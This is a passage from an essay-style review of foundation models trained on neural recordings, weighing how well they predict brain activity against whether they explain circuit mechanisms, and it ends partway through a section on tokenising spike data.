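# Foundation models of brain recordings: what they have shown about prediction and mechanism

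## Brain recordings and the models trained on them

A foundation model of brain recordings is a large neural network trained on recordings pooled from many animals or people, then adapted to a new individual or task with little extra data. Since about 2021, groups have trained such models on recordings of the electrical pulses of single neurons, videos of neurons that glow when active, and brain scans. These models predict brain activity better than earlier ones, which mostly learned from one animal at a time. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the models also explain how the brain produces that activity. AI researchers face a version of the same question, because some now train models on the internal activity of other AI systems to describe it.

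A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells. When its inputs push its voltage past a threshold, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike runs along the neuron's output fibre to its junctions with other neurons, called synapses. It makes the receiving cell a little more likely to fire if the sender is excitatory, and a little less likely if the sender is inhibitory. A circuit is a group of neurons, and the synapses linking them, that together do a job such as detecting which way an edge is moving.

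Circuits in mammals are large, and every recording samples only part of one. In *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*, Herculano-Houzel, Watson and Paxinos (2013) broke mouse brain tissue down into loose cell nuclei and counted them. They found about 5 million neurons in one hemisphere of the cortex, the brain's outer sheet. About 880,000 of these are in the visual areas, including 476,000 in the primary visual cortex, where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex.

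### What each method records

Electrodes record spikes most directly. An experimenter lowers a thin probe into the brain, and metal contacts along it pick up voltage changes around nearby neurons. The Neuropixels probe, a standard tool in mouse research, has 384 recording channels. The probes used for *Associations between in vitro, in vivo and in silico cell classes* sampled the voltage 30,000 times a second, easily fast enough to time a single spike.

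Each contact on a probe picks up several neurons at once, so software has to sort the spikes by shape and position into "units". Ideally each unit is one neuron, but often it is a blend of several. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) pooled 699 probe insertions from 139 mice in twelve laboratories and got 621,733 units, or 889 per insertion. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, or 108 per insertion. Most of the recordings used two probes at a time, so no single recording captured more than a small fraction of the units.

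Newer probes record more units at once. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) recorded about 1,139 units per session with two probes, each with four times the usual number of channels. When they reduced the same data to simulate standard probes, about 285 units remained. Even if all 1,139 were in the cortex of one hemisphere, they would be only about one in 4,400 of its neurons.

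In the same experiment, Chang and colleagues looked for pairs of neurons in different regions where the past activity of one helps to predict the other. They found more such pairs in a single session with the new probes than in four simulated sessions with standard probes, although the total number of channels was equal. Two neurons recorded in different sessions can't form a pair, so pooling sessions adds neurons but leaves most of the relations between them unobserved.

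Calcium imaging records many neurons at once but samples each one slowly. Researchers use mice whose neurons make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as happens when the cell spikes, and they film the tissue through a laser microscope. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, filmed between 8,014 and 10,246 neurons at once in each of four mice, about 1 per cent of the neurons in one hemisphere's visual areas. The microscope sampled each neuron 6.3 times a second, so a whole burst of spikes could fall between two samples, and software had to estimate the spiking from the glow. Only excitatory neurons carried the protein, so the inhibitory neurons in the same circuit were not recorded.

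Imaging can record many more neurons at once. Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* describes a simultaneous recording of one million mouse neurons, about a tenth of the cortex, counting both hemispheres. At that scale, the microscope samples each cell only about twice a second.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the main method in humans, measures blood oxygen rather than the activity of neurons. Blood oxygen changes because active tissue draws in fresh blood, and the response peaks four to five seconds after the neural event, according to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*. The scanner images the whole brain, divided into blocks of tissue called voxels. In *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, Logothetis (2008) estimated that a voxel of the size then typical, 55 cubic millimetres,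 contained 5.5 million neurons. However, his own figure for average density, 20,000 to 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, implies between 1.1 and 1.7 million. At that density, a modern voxel two millimetres on a side would still hold about 160,000 to 240,000.

Besides averaging, fMRI has the problem that it measures spiking only indirectly. In the monkey experiments that Logothetis reviews, the blood signal stayed strong where spiking had stopped. He concludes that the signal reflects the input to a region and the processing within it more than the spikes the region sends out, and that it may not distinguish excitation from inhibition. Even a model that predicted fMRI perfectly would therefore not be predicting spikes.

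### Pretraining and adaptation

In self-supervised training, a model learns by predicting hidden or future parts of its own input, without human labels. Language models learn this way from text, which is divided into words or pieces of words. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, explain that a recording can likewise be divided into pieces ("tokens"), such as the number of spikes in a short stretch of time. In the first stage, called pretraining, the trainers hide some of the tokens and the network predicts them from the rest. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error across the whole pool of data. The trainers then adapt the pretrained network to a new animal or task by fitting either the network itself or just a small addition to it.

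Training one model on recordings from many animals is difficult because a neuron recorded in one mouse has no counterpart in another, whereas a word is the same in every book. One common solution is to split the model into a large part trained on all the animals and a small part fitted separately for each one. The small part relates that animal's neurons to what the shared part computes. For a new mouse, researchers can freeze the shared part and fit only the small one, so a short recording can be enough.

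The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* draws on a decade of findings about populations of neurons to explain why recordings from different animals have something in common. Much of what a population does seems to lie in patterns of joint activity, which researchers can recover from different samples of its neurons. These patterns look alike across animals that perform the same behaviour. If this is right, training a network on many animals' recordings gives it many partial views of the same patterns. The essay says the patterns are often similar across related tasks too, but concedes that neuroscientists can't predict when they will be.

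### Two families of model

Some of these models predict brain activity from other brain activity. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalM*, trained one only on calcium recordings. They first convert each neuron's trace into tokens from a vocabulary shared by all neurons. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, then learns how the tokens depend on one another over time and across neurons. The pretrained model can forecast activity, and with an added output stage it can decode the animal's behaviour.

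Models in this family are well suited to incomplete recordings. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* used 20 sessions from the brain-wide map, each covering only three to seven of the eight brain areas under study. Its model is meant to infer the activity of the areas that a session missed. The paper tested this by holding back one recorded area from each session.

Other models predict activity from a stimulus. For example, Wang and colleagues' model of the mouse visual cortex predicts each neuron's response from a video and the animal's eye position, pupil size and running speed.

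Calling this second family "self-supervised" stretches the word. Nobody hides part of the video for the network to guess. The network receives the stimulus as its input and the recorded response as the right answer, which is what machine-learning researchers ordinarily call supervised training. The term fits only in the loose sense that the answers come from a microscope or a scanner, with no human labeller involved. The literature can mislead on this point. Serre and Pavlick list the mouse model among transformers that learn by filling in masked tokens. By Wang and colleagues' own account it is a network of convolutional and recurrent layers, fitted to pairs of video and response. (They did try adding the transformer's attention mechanism. It made little difference with the full data and did worse when data were scarce.)

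The two families can succeed for different reasons. A model that predicts activity from other activity may use any signal that correlates with the hidden activity, such as a neighbouring neuron that receives the same input or a change in arousal that raises activity across the whole population. A model that predicts activity from video doesn't receive the activity of neighbouring neurons, so it must compute responses from the pixels, in a way that may or may not resemble the brain's computation.

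### How researchers train and score the predictions

Training needs a number that says how wrong a prediction is. For spike counts a common choice is the Poisson loss. With *r* for the predicted rate (the expected number of spikes in a time bin) and *y* for the observed count, it is

loss = *r* − *y* × log(*r*)

summed over neurons and time bins, with the natural logarithm. Suppose a neuron fires 3 spikes in some bin. A model that predicted 2 gets a loss of 2 − 3 × 0.693, or −0.08. A model that predicted 0.5 gets 0.5 + 3 × 0.693, or 2.58. Lower is better, and the lowest possible value for this bin, −0.30, comes from predicting exactly 3.

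The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, the simplest description of random counts, in which events arrive independently at some average rate. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the prediction, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predicted rate gives to the observed count. The gap of 2.66 between the two models means that the three spikes were about 14 times as probable under the first as under the second. Random counts vary more at high rates. The Poisson loss allows for this, whereas squared error, the obvious alternative, penalises a miss of one spike equally whether the neuron fired once or fifty times. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy differed by 9.6 per cent in favour of the Poisson loss, even though their "counts" were estimates from calcium signals.

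The loss used to train a model is a poor measure of accuracy to report, because its size depends on how much each neuron fires. Researchers usually report the correlation between predicted and recorded responses instead. But a neuron responds differently each time a mouse watches the same video, and this noise keeps even a perfect model of the stimulus's effect from reaching a correlation of 1. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, point out that a raw correlation of 0.5 could come from an excellent model of a noisy neuron or a rather poor model of a reliable one.

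To correct for noise, researchers divide the raw correlation by the noise ceiling, which is the highest correlation possible given the noise. The result is the normalised correlation. For example, if the raw correlation is 0.35 and the ceiling is 0.50, the normalised correlation is 0.70.

Researchers estimate the ceiling by presenting the same stimulus repeatedly. Averaging the responses preserves the part caused by the stimulus and divides the noise variance by the number of repeats. Suppose the stimulus accounts for 1 unit of a neuron's variance and noise for 30. After ten repeats, the averaged response has a variance of 1 + 30/10 = 4, a quarter of which is signal. The ceiling is the square root of that quarter, 0.50. With forty repeats, the ceiling would rise to about 0.76 and the same model's raw correlation to about 0.53, so the normalised score would still be 0.70. In a real recording,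 the signal and noise variances aren't known beforehand. Earlier researchers estimated the ceiling by splitting the repeats into halves and correlating the two, but twenty repeats allow 92,378 such splits. Schoppe and colleagues derived a formula that gives the ceiling directly from the variance of single trials and the variance of their average.

A model with a score of 0.70 captures 49 per cent of the explainable variance, because that share is the square of the score.

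The score is also unaffected by constant errors in scale or offset. A model that predicted ten times the true firing rate at every moment would get a perfect score, and so would one that was always too high by the same amount. Schoppe and colleagues defend this by arguing that a simple linear adjustment fixes both errors.

I find the treatment of noise harder to defend.

The ceiling counts all variation that the stimulus doesn't explain as noise, which *Temporal recurrence as a general mechanism to explain neural responses* states as an assumption. Some of that variation follows the animal's running and arousal, or the activity of other neurons. Removing the part of the mouse model that handles running and pupil size reduced its accuracy by only 2.8 per cent, but the score comes from responses averaged over repeats, which cancels out much of behaviour's effect. The small loss is therefore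 weak evidence of how much behaviour affects these neurons from one trial to the next. The ceiling doesn't limit models that predict neural activity from other neural activity, because other neurons can carry information about the variation it counts as noise.

Published scores also depend on which neurons are kept and how the ceiling is estimated. Researchers often drop unreliable neurons before scoring. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* recorded 29,608 neurons and kept 14,504 for analysis, so its scores describe about half of the recorded neurons. The ceiling estimate becomes unreliable when the signal is weak. The fMRI study *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* set a minimum ceiling of 0.3 because some normalised correlations otherwise came out above 1.

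## What separates predicting a circuit from explaining it

Even if a model reached a normalised correlation of 1 for every neuron in a mouse's visual cortex, that score would not show which synapses produce the neurons' responses, what the inhibitory neurons contribute, or what would change if some of the cells died. The score measures only how closely the model's output matches the brain's, not how either output is produced.

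### Mechanisms, and models that describe them

Many philosophers of neuroscience hold that explaining a phenomenon means describing the mechanism behind it. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver defines a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce the phenomenon. For example, to explain why a neuron fires when an edge moves right but not when it moves left, a researcher would identify the cells that feed into it, say which excite it and which inhibit it, and show how the timing of their signals makes it respond to only one direction.

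Craver also gives a rule for deciding what counts as a part. Changing the part must change the behaviour of the whole, and activating the whole must change the part. The glowing protein in calcium imaging meets only the second condition. It lights up when the circuit is active, but if it stopped glowing, the circuit would carry on much as before.

Kaplan and Craver turned the definition into a requirement for models in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). The variables of an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the parts. A model may omit or simplify details, but if its variables correspond to nothing in the circuit, Kaplan and Craver count it as only a description of the phenomenon, however accurate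 it is. Rabiza (2024) applies the same idea to artificial networks, where explaining a decision means finding the components that produce it and the role of each.

Wang and colleagues' model of the mouse visual cortex meets the requirement only in its outputs. Each output represents one recorded neuron, but the units in the shared layers have no assigned cells. Those units may have come to correspond to something in the cortex during training, but experiments would have to test whether they did.

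People can also misunderstand one another when they apply this requirement, because a model can explain one thing about a circuit and not another. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* recommends that anyone who calls a network an explanation should define the word and specify which aspect of the brain is explained and which aspect of the network explains it. A network trained to recognise objects might explain why a visual area contains neurons that prefer curved shapes, if such units always appear when a network learns that task. It could do this without explaining how any neuron's synapses produce the preference.

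### Five tests

Nearly every paper reports how well its model predicts held-out data, meaning recordings of the same kind as the training data but not used in training. Predicting these recordings well shows that the model has learned regularities and hasn't just memorised examples. That may be enough for a device that will only work under the same conditions. But it is very weak evidence about mechanism, because a big table of stimuli and responses, with a rule for averaging between neighbouring entries, could also predict them well.

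The second test uses new kinds of input, so a model trained on films of natural scenes might have to predict responses to drifting stripes or moving dots. This catches a model that relies on a feature that is merely correlated, in natural films, with the one that drives the neuron. Passing is stronger evidence when the new input differs more from the old. But even a very strange video reaches the cortex through the same eye and the same intact circuit, so two different computations could produce the same responses to every video anyone has tried.

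In the third test, researchers check whether a fitted model's internal numbers predict facts not used in training, such as a neuron's type or which cells it connects to. Success shows that these numbers carry information about the circuit's anatomy, but not that the model explains how the circuit works. For example, if two types of cell respond differently to stripes, a list of their responses would be enough to tell them apart without describing a mechanism.

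The fourth test is whether a model can predict the effects of interventions. If the activity of three neurons, A, B and C, rises and falls together, A may drive B and B drive C, or A may drive both B and C directly. Silencing B would quiet C in the first case but not in the second. A model that predicts the right outcome has captured something about what causes what, at least for that intervention. Showing an animal a specially designed image doesn't count as an intervention here, because it changes the circuit's input but not the circuit itself.

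In *A digital twin should make a risky claim*, De Domenico, d'Andrea and colleagues (2026) propose making this test part of the definition of a digital twin. In neuroscience, the term means a model fitted to one animal's neurons so that researchers can experiment on the model instead of the neurons. They argue that a model should be called a digital twin only if scientists can update it, test it against intervention and show when it has failed.

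The fifth test, which comes from Kaplan and Craver, is whether the model's parts match the circuit's parts. A model that passed only this test could have the right anatomy and still work for the wrong reasons. If it passed only the fourth, it could correctly predict the effect of silencing a whole region without containing anything that corresponds to the cells there. A claim to have found the mechanism requires passing both tests for the same parts, which means that when the experimenter changes a part of the model and the matching part of the animal, the two effects agree.

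### Understanding is a separate achievement

A model could pass all five tests and its makers could still fail to understand it. A simulation of a mouse's cortex that was correct down to every ion channel would contain the mechanism. But if neuroscientists could only find out what the mouse would do next by running the simulation, few would say they understood the mouse.

Understanding here means having an account short enough for a person to reason with. Chirimuuta (2018) adopts the philosopher Henk de Regt's test for this in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*. Scientists find a theory intelligible if they can tell roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. A perfect oracle would fail this test because its users would get every answer but have no idea how the answers would change if circumstances did.

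Chirimuuta's main example comes from devices that let paralysed people move a cursor or a robotic arm by brain activity. For nearly three decades, researchers decoded intended movement with the population vector, a method from 1986. It gives each neuron in the motor cortex a preferred direction, the direction of movement for which it fires most. The neuron fires less as the movement turns away from that direction, following a cosine curve. The decoder represents each neuron as an arrow along its preferred direction, makes the arrow longer the further the neuron fires above its average, and adds up the arrows. It is easy to see that the estimate would swing to the right if all the neurons that prefer leftward movement fell silent.

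The method falsely assumes that typical neurons follow the cosine curve and that their preferred directions are spread evenly. It worked anyway, partly because users' brains adjusted to its bias as the users watched the cursor. Later decoders predicted better but were harder to understand. Chirimuuta concludes that predictive accuracy trades off against understanding, and that scientists often get understanding from simplified and literally false models. On this view, understanding doesn't depend on a faithful map of the mechanism. The reviewer of her book *The Brain Abstracted* agrees that most psychological concepts and models don't map clearly onto discrete causal mechanisms in the head.

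Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that deep networks are hard to understand but deny that there is any fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding. They seem to be right that it isn't fundamental. A history of decoders covers only how one technology improved, so it can't rule out that someone will find a short account of an accurate network. De Regt's test also depends on scientists' skills and background knowledge, so a network that is opaque today could become intelligible as people get better at analysing it. Chirimuuta's claim still holds as a description of what researchers now give up when they replace a cosine curve with millions of fitted numbers.

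In *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2026) argues that understanding is useful even when predictions are good, because it compresses knowledge into a short theory that a person can remember and apply to other problems. For example, Hubel and Wiesel's discovery that neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles suggested a hierarchy of feature detectors, which later inspired the convolutional networks of computer vision. But Zador doubts that taxpayers fund science for the pleasure of understanding, since the US government's main science agencies spend about 250 times as much as its arts endowment. He thinks the public would probably be content with opaque models if they delivered drugs and treatments for seizures.

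### Epicycles, nerve impulses and proteins

Ptolemy's astronomy is the standard example of prediction without explanation. Serre and Pavlick use it, as does Zador. In the second century, Ptolemy put each planet on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels along a larger circle around the Earth. When a planet is on the inner part of its epicycle, it appears to move backwards against the stars, as Mars does for about ten weeks every 26 months. The scheme predicted planetary positions well enough that astronomers used it for more than a thousand years.

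Ptolemy's model of the planets failed on an observation it had never been fitted to. In the model, Venus stays between the Earth and the sun, so it should never look full. In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus goes through a complete set of phases.

The parts of Ptolemy's model correspond to the real solar system better than its reputation suggests. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the motion around the epicycle reproduces the Earth's yearly orbit around the sun. The model therefore contained a piece of the true mechanism, but in three copies, each assigned to the wrong planet. A trained network could likewise contain part of the real mechanism in a form that nobody recognises.

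Epicycles are also quite easy to reason with, as the Mars example shows, so an account can be intelligible and wrong. Kepler's tables of 1627, which used the elliptical orbits that Newton later explained, cut the worst errors for Mars from several degrees to a fraction of a degree. Zador therefore understates the improvement in saying that predictions hardly got better when Newton's theory replaced Ptolemy's.

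The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, published in 1952, describe how a nerve fibre produces a spike. For Zador they show prediction and understanding arriving together: sodium rushes into the cell, potassium flows out more slowly, and the voltage shoots up and comes down again. The potassium part is

potassium current = *g* × *n*⁴ × (*V* − *E*)

where *V* is the voltage across the membrane, *E* is the voltage at which potassium would stop flowing, and *g* is the membrane's greatest possible conductance for potassium. The variable *n* runs from 0 to 1 and changes over time at a speed that depends on the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley pictured four particles in the membrane, each in the right position with probability *n*, which let potassium through only when all four were in place. If *n* is 0.5, the conductance is 0.5⁴, a sixteenth of its maximum. Sodium has a similar term with two variables of its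 own, which makes four variables in all.

To fit their equations, Hodgkin and Huxley held a squid's nerve fibre at a series of fixed voltages and measured the current at each. They then calculated what the fibre would do when its voltage was free to change. The equations produced a realistic spike, although they had not been fitted to any spikes. They predicted that the spike would travel at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. The equations also correctly predict the effect of an intervention. Setting the sodium term to zero eliminates the spike, and pufferfish poison, which blocks the sodium current, does the same in a real nerve.

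The voltage and the two currents in Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 equations are real, but the four particles were a guess, and Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the equations' success was no evidence for it. Decades later, biologists found that the potassium channel is a protein built from four subunits. That number matches the exponent in the equations, but Hodgkin and Huxley had remarked that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better and wasn't worth the trouble. The equations' excellent fit therefore hadn't revealed the parts one level down. Craver regards the equations as an incomplete explanation because they had the causes right at the level of currents but left open how the membrane opens and closes.

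AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's network for predicting a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, has become the usual modern example of prediction without explanation. It learned from shapes that biologists had worked out by experiment, and it predicts new ones so well that two of its developers shared a Nobel Prize. It predicts the finished shape but not how the chain folds into it. It is also weaker at predicting the effects of interventions. In *Can AlphaFold2 predict the impact of missense mutations on structure?* (2022), Buel and Walters gave the network sequences with single mutations known to disrupt a protein's structure, and it still predicted the normal shape. In Zador's view, it also lacks an explanatory model that a person could understand and reason from.

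AlphaFold is still useful to someone who needs a protein's shape. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) connects such networks to instrumentalism, the philosophical view that theories are tools for predicting observations. It concludes that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. Serre and Pavlick think brain models could be similarly useful for adjusting electrical stimulation in Parkinson's disease or helping people walk after a spinal injury, where an accurate forecast is valuable regardless of how it is produced.

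### From good prediction to mechanism: the optimistic argument

Many people hope for more than useful forecasts. Serre and Pavlick describe a growing optimism that, as foundation models improve, they will stop merely capturing correlations and uncover the processes that generate the data. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The model predicts activity far outside its training data.
2. Only a copy of the real mechanism could do that.
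3. So the model contains the mechanism.
4. Researchers can read the mechanism out of the model.

The third line follows from the first two, so the dispute is over the other three.

Whether a model predicts *far* outside its training data depends on how distance is measured, and researchers seldom specify a measure beforehand. Drifting stripes differ greatly from natural films in their pixels, but the change may be small for the circuit, since the same animal is watching a screen in the same apparatus. Good evidence would come from widening the gap in steps, say from films to stripes to a drugged or injured cortex, and recording where predictions become inaccurate. Simpler models should be tested at each step too, because a new stimulus that every model predicts well can't distinguish between them. Serre and Pavlick note that networks which play board games or solve analogies at a human level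 perform worse in situations unlike their training.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Without the word "only", it would commit an elementary fallacy: a model with the brain's mechanism would predict well, this model predicts well, so it has the brain's mechanism. Guest and Martin (2023) examine this kind of inference from a model's performance to claims about the brain in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*.

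The harder a task, the fewer ways there may be to do it, so two systems that both manage it are likely to have reached similar solutions. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) develops this idea for networks that find minimal solutions to hard tasks. As evidence of convergence, it cites vision research in which networks that do better at their task also have internal activity that better matches brain recordings. Early layers tend to match early visual areas, and later layers tend to match later ones.

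These matches are looser than they sound. Researchers usually fit each recorded neuron or voxel as a weighted sum of many network units. Suppose two network units compute the quantities *a* and *b*, while two neurons carry *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Weighted sums of the units fit both neurons perfectly, yet neither unit corresponds to either neuron. The match in order is also imperfect. In *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence*, Xiao-Jing Wang (2026), a theorist who did not help make the mouse model, cites a study in which the correlation between the layers' order and the anatomical order of the visual areas was about 0.6. Wang calls this correlation modest, and it accounts for a little over a third of the variance.

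A network can predict well without capturing the mechanism that produced the data. One network learned to predict simulated planetary orbits without learning Newton's law of gravitation. Serre and Pavlick also discuss Centaur, a language model that researchers trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than established cognitive models did. When critics removed the information about the task, Centaur stayed accurate in some cases because it was relying on regularities in the sequence of choices. A person couldn't do the task without the instructions, so in those cases Centaur wasn't doing what the participants did.

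Serre and Pavlick give a more general reason for doubt. Evolution and development produced the brain's mechanisms step by step, and each step limited the next. A network that grows more accurate with more data and computing power doesn't have these limits, so there is no particular reason to expect it to develop the same mechanisms.

Experiments could partly settle whether a network must work like a brain circuit to predict it well. Researchers could train several very different kinds of network until they all predict equally well on new inputs, then compare how they work internally. If the networks agreed closely, and networks that lacked the shared feature always failed, it would be much more plausible that only networks with that feature can predict so well. If two equally accurate networks worked differently, at most one could be a copy of the brain's mechanism. Researchers could run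 the same comparison on an artificial circuit whose mechanism they already know.

Whether a model copies a brain circuit also depends largely on what counts as a copy. A mechanical calculator and an electronic one give the same sums, and at some level both carry digits from column to column, but only one uses gears. Similarly, hard tasks might force networks and brains to share steps of computation even if their parts are quite different. The claim that a model reproduces the brain's computation is much more plausible than the claim that it reproduces the synapses, but enthusiasts often move from the first claim to the second.

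The last premise, that researchers can read the mechanism out, rests on interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside trained networks. Serre and Pavlick report successes in language models, where researchers have found components that continue a repeated sequence or suppress irrelevant input. Researchers have also found directions that can be added to a model's internal activity to change its output. When the model is given the word "good", adding one direction makes it produce "bad", and adding another makes it produce the Spanish "bueno". These results suggest experiments, such as testing whether similar relations between concepts hold among patterns of brain activity.

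A readout is first a finding about the network. To check it, researchers must change the part it describes and see whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted. To extend the claim to the brain, they must also experiment on the corresponding part of an animal's brain. Even a correct readout might run to thousands of pages, giving the mechanism in full without helping anyone understand it. Zador observes that scientists now need models of their models.

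### What neuroscientists propose instead

Serre and Pavlick see limited evidence that current models capture genuine mechanisms. They grant that the mouse model's fitted parameters partly agree with anatomy, but say this does not reveal how the cortex computes. In their view, even a simulator whose output was indistinguishable from a real animal's would meet only a predictive standard. They still recommend working with the models, by building in constraints that resemble those of evolution and development and by using interpretability to generate hypotheses about the brain. Such a hypothesis can be worth testing even if the brain turns out not to use the network's mechanism.

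Toneva (2026) similarly argues in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* that scientists can perturb and alter AI systems as they do flies and mice, even though these systems weren't built to explain the brain. One method is to adjust a language model so that its internal activity more closely resembles brain activity recorded while people do a natural task.

*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of models built up from the behaviour of receptors and cells, is less enthusiastic about foundation models. It classes them as predictive complements to mechanistic models and as benchmarks for those models. Foundation models don't directly explain how, for example, the balance of excitation and inhibition generates the activity they predict. The review also holds that recording at a finer scale doesn't solve this problem, since the mouse model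 leaves the same causal questions open as models of fMRI do.

Xiao-Jing Wang wants models based on the connectome, the map of which neurons or brain areas connect to which. Each area in such a model represents one brain area by design, so researchers don't have to work out afterwards which parts correspond. One such model, of the monkey cortex, performs a task in which the animal reports whether it saw a faint stimulus. When a monkey reports a stimulus that wasn't there, activity averaged over trials climbs gradually in part of the prefrontal cortex. In the model, activity jumps suddenly in each trial, at a different moment each time, and the gradual climb appears only in the average. Recordings from single trials could prove the model wrong.

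In a second example, a network with one excitatory and three inhibitory cell types learned to sort cards by a hidden rule that kept changing. When the researchers switched off one of the inhibitory types, the network's performance fell to chance. They couldn't have run that experiment directly on the mouse foundation model, because none of its outputs represents an inhibitory neuron.

Wang's approach has the opposite weakness to the foundation models', in that none of his examples predicts how thousands of individual neurons will respond to new films. He acknowledges that connectome-based models and trained networks have mostly developed separately, and he calls the first attempt to join them at large scale "a baby step". Putting real wiring into a model also doesn't guarantee that the wiring accounts for the model's behavior.

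*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates with a deliberately absurd model that reproducing an animal's behaviour doesn't require reproducing the mechanism behind it. The model connects the connectome of a worm, *C. elegans*, to a simulated fly's body. Signals from the body enter the worm's connectome, and a separate artificial network learns by trial and error to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs. The simulated fly walked like a real one, because the trained network could make up for the wrong brain. Worms have no legs, so the model can't be how either animal moves, and Brunton and colleagues say that it teaches nothing about worms or flies.

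The sphinx is a warning about the fifth test as much as about the first. Each of its neurons corresponds to a real neuron, but in the wrong animal. The sphinx was trained to imitate walking and it walked, so it doesn't refute the optimistic argument, which concerns prediction far outside the training data. Removing a neuron that a real fly needs for turning would be a more revealing test, because the sphinx has no corresponding neuron to remove.

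### Brunton, Mineault and the question of the body

In November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and Patrick Mineault, a neuroscientist who works on AI safety. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), they debated whether AI models that successfully predict brain activity will also help to explain how the brain works, and whether that understanding requires modelling the body. The two were due to discuss the subject again on 15 November at the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience. Several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars in the expectation that brain models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink were among those that released or began building such models in 2026.

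In their work on the sphinx, Brunton and her colleagues write that animal intelligence emerges from the interaction of nervous system and body, which is a reason to model the two together. But their experiment shows that adding a body isn't enough. They think virtual animals can powerfully complement experiments, provided that the components and the connections between brain and body are both based on biology.

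Others make a stronger case for considering the body. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that brains evolved together with bodies, and that neuroscientists who study one subsystem at a time often forget this. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) calls for models of the whole loop, in which the brain moves the body, the movement changes what the senses pick up, and the new input changes the brain.

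The mouse model represents the body only through recorded measurements, such as eye position. Those may be enough to predict how a neuron responds to a given image at a given eye position. But the model can't predict where the mouse will look next, or how a change in the visual cortex would alter the animal's movements and therefore what it sees next. Whether a model must include the body therefore depends on the phenomenon. A model of the brief response to a flashed image probably doesn't need to, but it is hard to see how a model of walking or searching a scene could leave the body out.

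Mineault's published work gives reasons to value these models even before they explain the brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) notes that people cope well with conditions unlike any they have met before and explore the world safely, and it looks to the brain for ways to give AI systems the same qualities. For that purpose, a model that reproduced the brain's robustness would be valuable even if no one understood how it worked. The paper also includes imitating bodies among its routes to robust sensory and motor systems.

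In *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (2026), Mineault looked back at forecasts neuroscientists published in 2014. He found that people are very bad at predicting technologies that improve exponentially, and that large tool-building projects had been useful because they showed that a capability was worth having, even when the proposed method failed. These findings are reasons not to dismiss foundation models for what they can't do yet, but they don't show that better prediction will lead to explanation.

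Thompson argues in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that much of the controversy over deep networks as brain models comes from disagreement about what would count as progress. Someone who wants a better prosthesis and someone who wants to know what inhibitory cells do can reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both be right, because they have different aims.

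Neuroscientists may not need to argue about whether a model explains a circuit. Kording (2026), in *Why We Systems Neuroscientists Should (Usually) Be Quietists*, sides with quietism, the philosophical term for declining to take up certain disputes instead of trying to win them. He wrote the essay against a recent analysis of the philosophy of research that joins neuroscience and AI, an analysis he thinks has things backwards. In practice, a quietist about brain models could report which of the five tests a model has passed without using the word "explains". Most papers would lose little by omitting it. The word matters when it leads people to expect something that nobody has tested, such as that a model that predicts a healthy cortex will also be right about a damaged one.

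## Models that fill in and forecast neural activity

Most results for models that predict neural activity from other neural activity fall under the first of the five tests, prediction of held-out recordings. To judge a score on that test, a reader needs to know what data the model received, what data its trainers withheld, and how well a much simpler method would have scored.

### Turning a recording into tokens

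Suppose a probe records three neurons for a tenth of a second. Neuron A fires 3, 12 and 47 milliseconds after the start, B fires at 15, 52, 58 and 71 milliseconds, and C fires only once, at 88. One way to prepare this for a network is to cut time into bins and count the spikes in each. Bins of 20 milliseconds give:

| Neuron | 0–20 ms | 20–40 ms | 40–60 ms | 60–80 ms | 80–100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
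| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Neural Data Transformer (NDT), which Ye and Pandarinath introduced in 2021, treats each column as a token. It would receive this recording as five tokens, starting with (2, 1, 0). Binning discards the exact spike times. This format also ties each neuron to a position in the list, so such models often need a separate input layer for each session.

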